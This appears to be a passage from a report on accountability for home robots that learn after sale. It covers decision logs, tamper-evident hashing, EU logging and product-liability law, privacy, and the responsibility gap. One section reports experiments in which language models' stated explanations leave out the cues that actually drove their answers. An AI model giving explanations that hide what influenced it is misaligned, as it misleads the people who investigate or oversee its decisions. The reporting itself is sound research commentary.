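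A recorder that stores inputs $o_t$ and actions $a_t$ leaves at least three explanations for why the robot took the heart pills. It may have retrieved the ambiguous note and taken "the man" to be its owner. It may have retrieved nothing relevant and gone to the kitchen because other people's homes in its training data had pills there. Or it may have been looking for something else on that shelf and mistaken the box for it. The request, the route and the grip would look the same in all three cases, but the fault would probably lie in the memory in the first case, the training in the second and the vision system in the third.

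With the missing pieces, an investigator could run the decision again. The 2020 framework uses a test from why-because analysis, a method of tracing causes, which counts one event as a cause of another only if the second would not have happened without the first. To apply the test here, the investigator would run the model repeatedly with the same request, weights and software, both with and without the note. If, in an invented example, the model chose the neighbour's box in 95 of 100 runs with the note and 4 of 100 without it, the note almost certainly caused the mistake. The runs must be repeated because random numbers affect the model's choice, and because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware.

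An investigator needs the robot's memory as it was that morning, because it may have changed since. If the family told the robot about the mistake, its memory editor may have changed the note to "The neighbour's heart pills". A replay with the corrected note would probably not reproduce the error, making the robot look incapable of it. An update to the model's weights could mislead the investigator in the same way.

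The draft standard has no dedicated field for the contents of memory, the model's weights or the model's version. Its optional version number describes the robot, and in the worked example it is "4", for a fourth-generation NAO. A manufacturer could record this information in fields it defines itself, but an investigator from another manufacturer might not know how to read them.

Keeping the pieces need not take much space. A model with 27 billion weights, such as the writer in AgiBot's LIFE, takes up 54 GB at two bytes per weight, which is too much to copy for every decision. But if a thousand robots run the same model, the maker can keep one copy and each robot can log which version it used. A robot that updates its own weights at home needs its own copies. The system can store every addition, edit and deletion to the memory in order, and use them to rebuild the memory as it was at 9:14.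 Or it can save only $c_t$, the items the model received, which is enough to replay the model's choice but not to find out why retrieval ranked the note first.

### The robot's own explanation

The family could ask the robot why it brought that box. It might reply, "You asked for your pills, and they are kept in the kitchen." This answer sounds reasonable and fits two of the three explanations.

A logged reason is reliable when a fixed rule produced it. In the draft standard's example, a wheeled robot turns left and records "obstacle detected". If the program always turns left when it detects an obstacle, the recorded reason is the cause. A language model, however, generates its reason as text, as it does its other answers. If someone asks the next day why it acted, the model has no access to the earlier computation and constructs an answer from whatever the system now puts in its context.

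Experiments with language models show that a model's explanation of its answer can omit what influenced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added cues that pointed to wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, for instance by making "A" the correct option in all the examples. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned the cue. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave hints to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Neither study involved a robot, and newer models may do better or worse.

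Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is still worth logging because later steps depend on it. If the robot wrote "the note says the man's pills are in the kitchen" before setting off, the investigator has a strong lead and can test it by removing the note and seeing whether the action changes.

### Showing that nobody has edited the log

In a dispute over the heart pills, the maker probably holds the log and has an interest in what it contains. The draft standard's checksum would not reassure the family, because it uses a non-cryptographic function. This catches accidental damage, but anyone who alters a record can compute a new checksum to match. The draft also specifies a 64-bit result but allows only eight hexadecimal characters for it, which hold 32 bits.

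A tamper-evident log links the records together. It uses a cryptographic hash function $H$, which turns any data into a short fingerprint in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. Each new fingerprint covers the latest record $r_i$ and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\Vert\,r_i)$$

The symbol $\Vert$ means joining the two pieces of data. Changing "neighbour's box" to "owner's box" in record 500 changes $h_{500}$ and therefore every later fingerprint.

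The chain alone does not stop a maker that controls the entire log, since it can edit record 500 and recompute everything after it. The robot therefore has to send its latest fingerprint to an independent party regularly, say once an hour. A rewritten log will no longer match the fingerprints already deposited. The independent party learns nothing about the home, because a fingerprint does not reveal the records behind it. The maker could still edit recent records before their fingerprint is deposited, and the chain cannot show that a record, such as a caption, was true when the robot wrote it.

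A tamper-evident log can still allow deletion. The chain can include a fingerprint of each record instead of the record itself. The system computes the fingerprint from the record and a random number, which it stores beside the record. To delete the note about the heart pills, the system destroys the note and its random number but leaves the fingerprint. The chain still passes verification, and an investigator can see that someone deleted a record from that day but cannot recover what it said. Without the random number, nobody can confirm a guess such as "heart pills" by computing its fingerprint.

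### Logging duties in EU law

Two European laws require logs of this general kind. The AI Act does so for "high-risk" systems, and the Machinery Regulation for machines with certain kinds of software. Their provisions, with the dates as they stood in December 2026, are:

| Provision | Duty | Retention | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers must build high-risk systems that can record events automatically | The capability must last for the system's lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
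| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control | At least six months | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations using the systems must keep the logs under their control | At least six months | The same dates |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III | Machines must allow a log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload | 20 January 2027 |
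| Machinery Regulation, Annex III | Machines with self-evolving, autonomous control must allow recording of safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | One year | 20 January 2027 |

Article 12 requires logging of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale, and to supervising the system in use. It lists what to record only for some remote biometric identification systems, and it does not mention memory contents or weights. The six-month periods apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

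An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 set the AI Act's dates. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the earlier date covers listed uses such as recruitment, workforce management and biometrics, and the later one covers AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A maker can therefore keep a model outside the Act by selling it shortly before the deadline and not changing its design significantly, although stricter rules apply to systems for public authorities.

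Legal summaries disagree about whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly to AI in machinery. National Law Review lists machinery among the products with the August 2028 date. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the amendment removed AI in products under the Machinery Regulation from the direct scope of those rules. Mondaq's statement is more specific, and Legal 500's later examples do not include machinery, so a warehouse robot will mainly have to satisfy the Machinery Regulation, unless it also does something on the AI Act's high-risk list, such as evaluating the workers around it.

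Neither law covers most home robots. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that already come under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, so it does not cover the ordinary robot vacuum. Under the AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and product law also requires an outside body to assess that product, which is unusual for consumer electronics. Article 26's duties do not apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the older man would not have to keep logs.

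A humanoid that does housework may or may not count as a "household appliance". Even if it doesn't, the Machinery Regulation would help the older man's family only a little. The one-year duty concerns systems that perform safety functions, such as stopping before a collision, whereas fetching the wrong box is a mistake in an ordinary task. The regulation also provides for both kinds of record only so that a manufacturer can show the authorities that it complies, and gives an injured person no right to see them. A robot sold as a medical device for managing medicines could fall under Article 12 from August 2028. The kitchen robot will probably have a useful log only if its maker decided to keep one.

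### Whether evidence and erasure conflict

The case for an unavoidable conflict between accountability and privacy has five steps:

1. Explaining a robot's decision requires the information that shaped it.
2. In a home, that information is often about bystanders.
3. Nobody can tell beforehand which records an investigation will need.
4. The robot must therefore keep all of them for as long as a dispute might arise.
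5. Bystanders are entitled to have records about them deleted sooner than that.

As the replay shows, investigators do need the information behind a decision, but mainly to explain why it was made. The exoskeleton's recorder stored a few numbers a second and no pictures, which was enough to identify a power failure. For the pill box, the investigator needs the note, and probably the two images, to see that the note was about somebody else.

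That information does concern a bystander, and an investigator needs the sensitive part of it. If the neighbour and the label were blurred in the images, the investigator could not tell whose pills they were. But a single decision draws on few records. Replaying the pill-box decision requires one note and two images out of perhaps months of memory.

When a robot writes a record, nobody can tell whether it will be needed as evidence. Once the robot acts on stored records, however, the system can identify exactly which ones it retrieved and preserve them at that moment. This does not help in disputes about something the robot saw but did not act on.

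It follows that a robot should keep the data it used until people have had time to notice any harm, but not that it should keep everything.

The bystander's right to erasure also has limits, such as the GDPR's exception for legal claims. But that exception is a weak justification for keeping every visitor's image in case somebody collapses, because by the same reasoning a maker would never have to delete anything.

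A conflict remains when the neighbour asks for deletion before the robot has used the note. Deleting everything, including the note, would protect the neighbour's privacy and prevent the accident, but partial deletion would leave the robot acting on a note that nobody can check.

### The OpenAI order and the Taiwan vacuum

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to search the chats for copies of their articles.

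The order affected free accounts and most paid personal ones, and almost none of their users had anything to do with the lawsuit. The court had accepted the demand to keep everything because nobody could yet say which chats mattered. OpenAI stored the data separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. Its duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved.

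This case involved text records and no injury by a robot, but a maker that stores its customers' robot memories on its own servers could receive a similar order, perhaps in a dispute with a competitor. The maker would then have to keep the neighbour's images because of a lawsuit he had never heard of. A court would find it harder to prevent deletion if the memories were stored separately in ten thousand homes.

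A case from Taiwan raises the opposite problem, because the evidence was reliable but recording it was a crime. In September 2023 a husband found a stranger's toothbrush at the couple's holiday home, and garage video showed an unknown man driving his wife there. On 24 December he opened the app for the home's robot vacuum because, he said, he wanted to speak to her through the vacuum. Complex's *Man Wins $16,000 Proving Wife's Affair* reports that he began recording after he saw another man on the live feed.

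He sued his wife and the man for NT$2 million for infringing his marital rights. The civil court accepted the footage and awarded him NT$500,000 (about US$16,000). His wife then complained about the recording. In August 2026 a criminal court in Taoyuan convicted him of recording private activity without consent, and gave him a five-month prison term and a fine of NT$150,000. As Fradella and colleagues argue, both rulings are defensible.

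The criminal court rejected the husband's argument that the civil court's use of the video made the recording lawful. It also held that the vacuum's lights and voice alerts did not prove that his wife knew about the recording or had agreed to it, according to Hindustan Times' *Husband fined ₹4.4 lakh, jailed for 5 months for using robot vacuum*. The ruling binds nobody outside Taiwan, but it is relevant to makers who rely on coloured lights to inform guests.

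The husband chose to press record, which made his guilt fairly easy to establish. A robot that stores images all day as part of its normal operation would have captured the same scene without anyone choosing to record it, and he could have searched its memory for "the man with the toothbrush". His wife would have been no better off, but it is less clear whether he would have committed a crime.

### Keeping less and still being able to explain

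Designers can reduce the amount of evidence they hold in several ways. To illustrate the scale, suppose a robot logs 10 kB of state data (positions, forces, commands and decisions) a second, while its camera produces 0.25 MB of video a second. Running continuously for a day, it would produce 864 MB of state data and 21.6 GB of video.

| | Per day | Time to fill 64 GB | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
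| State data | 0.86 GB | 74 days | 158 GB |
| Video | 21.6 GB | 3 days | 4.0 TB |

An overwriting buffer, like the one in the ethical black box, automatically deletes old data. How long it should keep data depends on how quickly people discover harm. Winfield and colleagues give 17 to 25 hours for an aircraft's recorder and as little as 30 seconds for a car's, which is enough because people usually notice a crash immediately. A wrong tablet may take weeks to cause symptoms, so a robot that hands out medication would need a much longer buffer.

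A small memory card limits how long a robot's data is kept only if the data isn't copied elsewhere. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a black box for robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals. It has its own power supply, and its filters can skip readings that have barely changed. When a robot returns to its charging station, it copies the log to a central server. This helps technicians diagnose faults remotely, but the deletion period then depends on the server.

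Event-triggered saving keeps only the data around an incident. If the robot saves a minute of video before and after each of ten events a day, it stores 300 MB, or 1.4% of the day's footage. It must still film continuously and hold the video briefly to capture the minute before each event. The larger problem is that the robot may not recognise an incident. A sensor can detect the jolt of a collision, but when the robot handed over the heart pills, it had completed its task successfully as far as it could tell, so it would have saved nothing. The fictional care robot that missed a fall would not have saved anything about the fall either.

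For mistakes of this kind, the action itself is a better trigger for saving a log. Whenever the robot hands someone an object, it could save the request, the retrieved items and the model version. If it makes 200 such decisions a day, each with 20 kB of text and two 200 kB images, the logs would take up 84 MB a day, about a tenth of the state data. That is little enough to store, but some of the images would show the neighbour's face and medicine.

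Logging a robot's states without video protects privacy better. Records of positions and forces can prove that the robot took a box from the kitchen shelf at 9:14 and gave it to somebody, but not what was printed on the box. These records still contain personal information, since months of a robot's movements reveal when people eat, sleep and leave the house. In the fictional care-home investigation, the log included the location of everyone in the flat.

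Sealed access keeps the sensitive part of the records but makes it hard to open. The robot could encrypt its decision records and split the key among the owner, the maker and an independent investigator, so that any two of them could open the records after an accident. Neither the husband in Taiwan nor a curious engineer could then browse the records alone. The owner and the maker could still open them together, and the neighbour has no share of the key, so the rules would need to require the investigator's share whenever a bystander appears in them. Article 18 of the GDPR contains a similar idea, called restriction, which lets an organisation store someone's data but use it only for a few purposes, such as legal claims.

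In the pill-box case, a combination of measures would work better than any single one. The robot would overwrite its video after three days, keep state data for 74, and seal the record of each handover for the same period. If the older man took a wrong tablet every morning and fell ill after a month, the video of the first handover would already have been overwritten, but the request, the note and the two images would still be available for a replay. The neighbour would have to accept that his images remained under seal until the period ended, even if the robot had removed them from its searchable memory at his request.

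## Who answers for behaviour learned after sale

Suppose investigators replay the pill-box decision and find that the robot brought the heart pills because of something it had learned since the older man bought it. Nobody at the maker programmed that behaviour, and nobody in the house intended it. The man's family may want someone to explain the mistake, someone to blame and someone to pay the hospital bill, and these may be different people.

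Someone who is accountable for an event must explain and justify it to people entitled to ask, and face consequences if the explanation is poor. Someone is morally responsible for a harm if other people can fairly blame them for it. Legal liability is an obligation that a court can enforce, usually to pay compensation. An engineer can be accountable for an update without having done anything blameworthy. A company can be liable for an injury that none of its staff could have prevented, so a court can award damages without deciding who is to blame. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, expect that societies will soon have to decide whom to blame and how to collect damages when a highly autonomous robot surgeon removes a healthy organ.

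### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines break the usual connection between a machine's behaviour and the people behind it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it and can foresee what it will do.
2. The maker cannot foresee what a learning machine will do once it has learned from experience.
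3. The owner cannot foresee this either.
4. The machine itself is not the kind of thing that can be responsible.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible.

With an ordinary machine, the maker answers for how it works and the owner for how they use it. A learning machine picks up some of its behaviour from its surroundings, so the maker loses some control over it as it learns, but the owner does not gain that control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

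He was writing about machines that change their own internal rules or weights. The argument also applies to a robot with fixed weights if its stored notes change how it acts.

### What makers and owners can foresee

A drunk driver may have little control at the moment of a crash, but people blame him because he had control when he decided to drink and then drive. Earlier control can therefore be enough for responsibility, even if the driver could not foresee whom he would hit. If the same standard applies to robots, a maker can be responsible for a mistake that it could not have predicted in detail.

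To be responsible, the maker must still have been able to foresee a fairly specific problem. Every maker knows that something may go wrong, and if that were enough, every accident would be somebody's fault. An engineer can't act on the prediction that a robot will change, but can act on the prediction that it will sometimes fetch the wrong medicines because its notes don't record whose they are. Much of the disagreement about the responsibility gap is about how specific the foresight has to be.

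Makers can foresee more than Matthias's argument allows. They choose whether a product learns at all, whom it learns from and which actions the learning can affect. AgiBot's staff, for instance, decided what counts as an event worth recording in LIFE. A maker also has many robots to observe. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 robots each hand over medicine twice a day and pick the wrong box once in a million times. That makes 7.3 million handovers a year and an expected 7.3 mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a year without any is

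$$(1-10^{-6})^{7{,}300{,}000}\approx e^{-7.3}\approx 0.07\%$$

The maker cannot tell which home will get the wrong box, but it can be almost certain that some home will. A single owner, with 730 handovers a year, has only about a 0.07% chance of a mistake in a year. The calculation assumes that the maker knows the error rate, which may change as the robots learn, but a maker that monitors its robots can notice such a change far sooner than any household can.

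Matthias's claim about the owner is harder to dispute. An owner knows things the maker doesn't, such as where he keeps his tablets and who has visited. But he doesn't know what the robot has inferred from them unless he can read its memory, and even then, few people will read months of notes.

The conclusion that nobody is responsible also depends on looking for a single person who had enough control. At a robot company, one team may have written the memory editor, another may have tuned retrieval, and a manager may have decided not to test ambiguous notes. Each could bear part of the responsibility, even though it is hard to divide among them. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

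These objections do not cover the case in which a maker limits what its robot can learn, tests it thoroughly and watches for problems, but the robot still causes a harm that no reasonable person would have anticipated. Nobody is then to blame, but the same is true of many accidents with ladders and medicines, and few people think those reveal a gap in morality. Those who believe there is such a gap reply that a robot, unlike a ladder, selects an action as a person does. This explains why people would feel that somebody must be to blame, but it does not show that they are right.

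### Four gaps, or none

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias had run several problems together. They distinguished the following gaps, shown here with examples from robots:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | No engineer was careless, but the man got the wrong pills |
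| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their part to the people affected | The maker's staff cannot tell the family why the robot chose that box |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | A city lends robots to frail residents and cannot justify how they behave |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job | No team at the maker considers ambiguous notes its problem |

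This division is useful because each gap has its own remedy. A good decision log may let the maker explain the mistake without making anyone blameworthy. Assigning a team to review what the robots learn about medicines can close the gap in active responsibility before anyone is hurt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's general remedy is "meaningful human control", which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and at least one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. This is a demanding standard for a product in thousands of homes. The older man doesn't meet the second requirement, so somebody at the maker would have to.

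Daniel Tigard denied that the problem exists in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argued that people hold someone responsible in several ways, including asking for reasons, criticising, demanding amends and correcting behaviour. People already adapt these practices to children, companies and others who are not ordinary adults, and he thinks they can adapt them to machines. The family could correct the robot, demand an explanation from the maker and expect the neighbour to apologise for leaving his pills behind.

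Tigard is right that people can still do plenty when they can't find a culprit. But correcting a robot is closer to repairing it than to blaming it, since the robot owes nobody an apology and has no money to pay damages. His argument works better against the claim that learning machines paralyse the whole practice of responsibility than against the narrower claim that some harms have no culprit. Matthias needs the broader claim to show that people must choose between accepting a responsibility gap and giving up the machines, because people could more easily accept that some harms have no culprit.

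The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had nearly the opposite worry, that people would too readily find someone to blame, and that it would be the person nearest the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared that person to the part of a car that collapses to protect its passengers, except that the person takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. Winfield and colleagues cite her idea when they discuss robot accidents, and note that her cases come from aviation, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles.

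One of those cases is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had found that she was looking at her phone and that Uber's safety procedures and supervision of drivers were inadequate. She therefore bore some of the blame, and Elish's concern is better understood as being about how people divide it. The case did not involve a product that learned after sale, but the maker of a home robot that did could also argue that the owner had taught it.

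Workers are in a similar position. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical case in which a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague. The driver brakes in time, but if he had been half a second slower, he would have been the obvious person to blame and would have had no record to show where the fault lay.

### Three ways to learn the wrong lesson

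The robot could have learned from its owner, from a visitor or from other people's homes to fetch the neighbour's pills. In each version below, the older man asks for his pills, swallows what the robot brings him and collapses.

In the first, the man kept his tablets on the kitchen shelf and told the robot to fetch them from there. He later moved them to the bathroom and forgot to tell it. When the neighbour left his own box on the shelf, the robot followed the old instruction. The man had some control, because he gave the instruction and could have withdrawn it. A human carer might also make the same mistake. Elish's warning is most relevant here, since "he taught it himself" is true and makes further questions seem unnecessary. But the maker could easily have foreseen that people often move their things. Its failing seems more serious, because it let an old instruction about medicine stand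 without having the robot read the label.

In the second version, the visiting neighbour asks the robot to bring him his pills from the kitchen shelf. The robot records that pills are kept there, but not who asked for them. The neighbour was careless to leave the box behind, and he could reasonably apologise for that. But he had no reason to think that a request made over coffee would affect what the robot did for someone else months later, and he never agreed to teach it. The maker decided that anyone in the room could change the robot's later behaviour, so Matthias's claim that the maker lacked control is not convincing here.

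In the third version, the maker updates the whole fleet after training on video from thousands of other homes, where most people keep medicines in the kitchen. After the update, the robot looks there first and takes the only pill box it finds. Nobody in the older man's house has taught it anything, and the other families were just putting their medicines where they wanted them. Only the maker could test the update before releasing it, and as an organisation it had more control than in either of the other versions. Yet it may be hardest here to blame any particular employee, because different groups collected the video, trained the model and approved the release. Matthias's gap is therefore narrow for the company's responsibility but much wider for that of any individual.

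In the third version, there might be nobody to blame if the maker had tested the update on homes like this one and found no problem. The family would still be entitled to an explanation, and probably to compensation. A court can award compensation under product liability law without deciding who is to blame.

### Liability without fault

The European Union's main law on compensation for such injuries is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Both directives make manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This avoids Matthias's problem, since a court can find a robot unsafe without deciding whether anyone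 could have foreseen what it did.

The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. Article 7 requires a court assessing a product's safety to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. Recital 32 goes further, though it is less binding than an article. It says a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This is close to the philosophical objection that makers choose to let their products learn.

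Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. This defence could have defeated most claims about learning robots. The directive removes it where the defect is due to software, an update, a connected service or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control, so a manufacturer that can update the robot in the older man's kitchen cannot escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when it was sold.

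This protection is weaker for a robot that learns entirely at home and can't receive updates. Its maker could argue that it lost control of the robot at the sale and that the defect arose later. The family would reply that a design which lets a robot learn dangerous habits was defective from the start, and recital 32 supports them. Cutting a robot off from its maker would be good for privacy, but it would also give the maker its best chance of avoiding liability.

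Foresight does matter in a different defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. One company's ignorance is therefore no excuse. Misattributed memories are a known problem, and AgiBot's own report described an agent that assigned an ownerless cup to the wrong person. A manufacturer would struggle to prove that the defect behind a mix-up of two men's pills could not have been discovered. Member states may also restrict this defence.

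The maker might also cite recital 13, which says that information is not a product, and argue that the fault lay in a note about the household, which was information. This argument seems poor, because the maker's software wrote the note, retrieved it and acted on it without opening the images. But no court has yet applied the directive, so nobody knows how judges will separate a robot's memory from its software.

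The source of the lesson would affect the claim as follows:

| Source of the lesson | Effect on the family's claim against the maker |
|---|---|
| The owner | A court may reduce the compensation if the man was at fault, for instance in leaving an old instruction in place or not reading the label. It must also consider foreseeable lapses of attention and the needs of the people for whom the robot is intended |
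| The neighbour | His carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes the injured man, though national law may let the maker recover some of it from him |
| A fleet update | The maker cannot argue that the defect arose after sale, because the update was within its control |

In all three versions the family must still show that the robot was defective. This may be hardest in the first, because a robot that follows its owner's instructions may seem to be working properly. The family's best argument would be that the public can expect a robot sold to help elderly people to check the label before it hands over medicine.

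The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a breach of privacy alone. The older man could claim for his hospital stay. To claim for the exposure of his heart condition, the neighbour would have to rely on the GDPR, which has its own right to compensation.

### Evidence and presumptions

In the fictional care-robot accident that Winfield and colleagues described in 2020, the family would have depended entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what went wrong. Under Article 9 of the directive, however, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds once claimants have presented enough facts to make their claim plausible. This can include new documents that the manufacturer must compile from its records. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from the claimants, which matters if the robot stores its memory in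 their home.

Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and consider the interests of third parties. In the pill-box case, a judge could order the maker to hand over the note, the two images and the test results for the relevant software version, but not months of other records from the household. The judge would also have to consider the neighbour's privacy.

The court presumes that the robot was defective if the maker did not disclose evidence it should have, if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A robot without a legally required logging function fails to meet such a requirement, but the law does not require most home robots to have one.

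Another presumption is probably more useful in a claim involving a learning robot. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal role, even after disclosure, claimants only need to show that the defect or causal link is likely. Recital 48 cites machine learning as an example of such complexity. Claimants need not explain how the AI system works to establish the difficulty, so the family would not have to trace the mistake to particular weights or training clips.

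The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, and the best evidence would often be a record of what the robot retrieved before it acted. The directive doesn't require makers to keep such a record, and a maker can't disclose what it has already deleted. But a maker that keeps nothing may be unable to rebut a presumption, which gives it a commercial reason to save a small, sealed record of each handover of medicine.

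### An uneven start across Europe

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many countries were slow to pass them. About two months before the deadline of 9 December 2026, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 states had started, and the remaining 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress.

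A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany has published its act since that count, on 27 October. German courts will be able to order third parties such as suppliers and software providers to disclose evidence, but the presumption of a defect applies only when the defendant refuses. A company that hosts robot memories for the maker could therefore have to produce them. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a new law in November, but with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland had not even published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline.

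The national versions also differ in ways that matter for learning robots. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, so claimants there may get help with proof more easily.

If a country is late in putting a directive into national law, an injured person there can't normally enforce it directly against a company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where the wording of that law permits, and the person may be able to sue the state for the delay. These options are a poor substitute for the directive when a robot learned something dangerous after sale, because the older laws let a maker escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale.

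The older rules will also continue to cover robots already on the market, even in countries that have finished adopting the new ones. Two identical robots, one sold in November 2026 and the other in January 2027, could learn the same behaviour from the same update and leave their owners with different rights. A later change might bring the older robot under the new rules, because recital 40 treats a product as newly supplied when an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it. Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial only if it alters the robot's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases or changes the hazard. Learning where a household keeps its pills would probably not meet that test.

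### Limits on what a machine may learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation tries to prevent some injuries by limiting what machines can learn. Annex III covers control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.

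A warehouse robot could therefore learn a quicker route between two shelves, but if workers usually move out of its way, it could not learn to leave less distance for stopping. The regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards they can foresee from the ways the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve.

An outside body must assess products in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. Intertek, which tests products for manufacturers, argues that the term may cover models whose parameters stay fixed after deployment if they were trained to respond flexibly to new inputs. This reading would cover a great many neural networks, and Intertek has a commercial interest in a broad reading. A reading limited to changes in the weights would miss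 robots whose behaviour changes through their memories.

These limits would not have prevented the older man's accident, because fetching a box from a kitchen shelf is within the robot's task and movement space.

### Changes planned in advance

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have it assessed again after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes from this reassessment if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will stay within the rules as it changes.

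A maker of a medical robot might specify that it will adapt its walking speed to each patient, between 0.2 and 0.8 metres a second, and provide tests across that range. Learning within those limits would need no new assessment. If the maker wrote only that "the robot will adapt to its user", nearly anything it learned could count as planned, and the exemption would defeat the purpose of assessing the robot. How well the exemption works therefore depends largely on how much detail assessors demand.

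Planning in this way also weakens the argument that makers cannot foresee what a learning machine will do. A maker that has documented a range of behaviour can hardly call anything within it unforeseeable. If the robot goes outside that range, the maker has to explain why the limits failed. In either case someone is responsible for monitoring what the robot learns, even though no engineer has been identified as blameworthy.

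Under the July 2026 amendment on machinery, the exemption will not apply directly to most factory and warehouse robots. Instead, the European Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with effect from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Social Europe's article objects that this leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific obligations until then. The objection is fair for matters such as the quality of training data, but the limits on self-evolving behaviour will apply from January 2027.

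The United States has a similar system for medical devices. In December 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The FDA's 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The guidance separates changes that go to every device from those that adapt a device to one clinic or patient. This distinction would also be useful for household robots, because an update to the whole fleet needs different tests from behaviour that one robot learns from its owner.

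An ordinary robot that fetches things would not come under this system, but one sold to manage medicines might. Its maker could get a plan authorised for improving how the robot reads labels, but that plan would not cover a habit the robot picked up from a visitor.

In the United States, patients harmed by a medical device generally have to sue under state law for compensation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval through the FDA's most demanding route blocks many such claims. Most AI-enabled devices reach the market through easier routes, which usually give makers less protection. Approval protects makers much less under the EU directive, which excuses them on this ground only if complying with the law made the product defective.

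## How stored memories change behaviour while the model stays fixed

A robot's stored notes can change its behaviour while its model stays fixed, because the notes it retrieves are part of the input to each decision. For example, a visitor who asks a robot for his pills over coffee may change what it does for its owner months later. Nearly all the experiments on this effect used software agents. How far their results apply to robots depends partly on what processing or checks come between a robot's memory and its motors.

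### What counts as behavioural drift

A disposition is a stable tendency to act a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Behavioural drift is a change in a deployed system's dispositions that comes from its accumulated experience and that nobody responsible for the system chose.

Write $P(a\mid o,M)$ for the probability that a system with memory $M$ takes action $a$ in situation $o$. If the weights and software stay the same, the system's dispositions have changed between its first day and day $t$ when, for some situation and action,

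$$P(a\mid o,M_t)\neq P(a\mid o,M_0)$$

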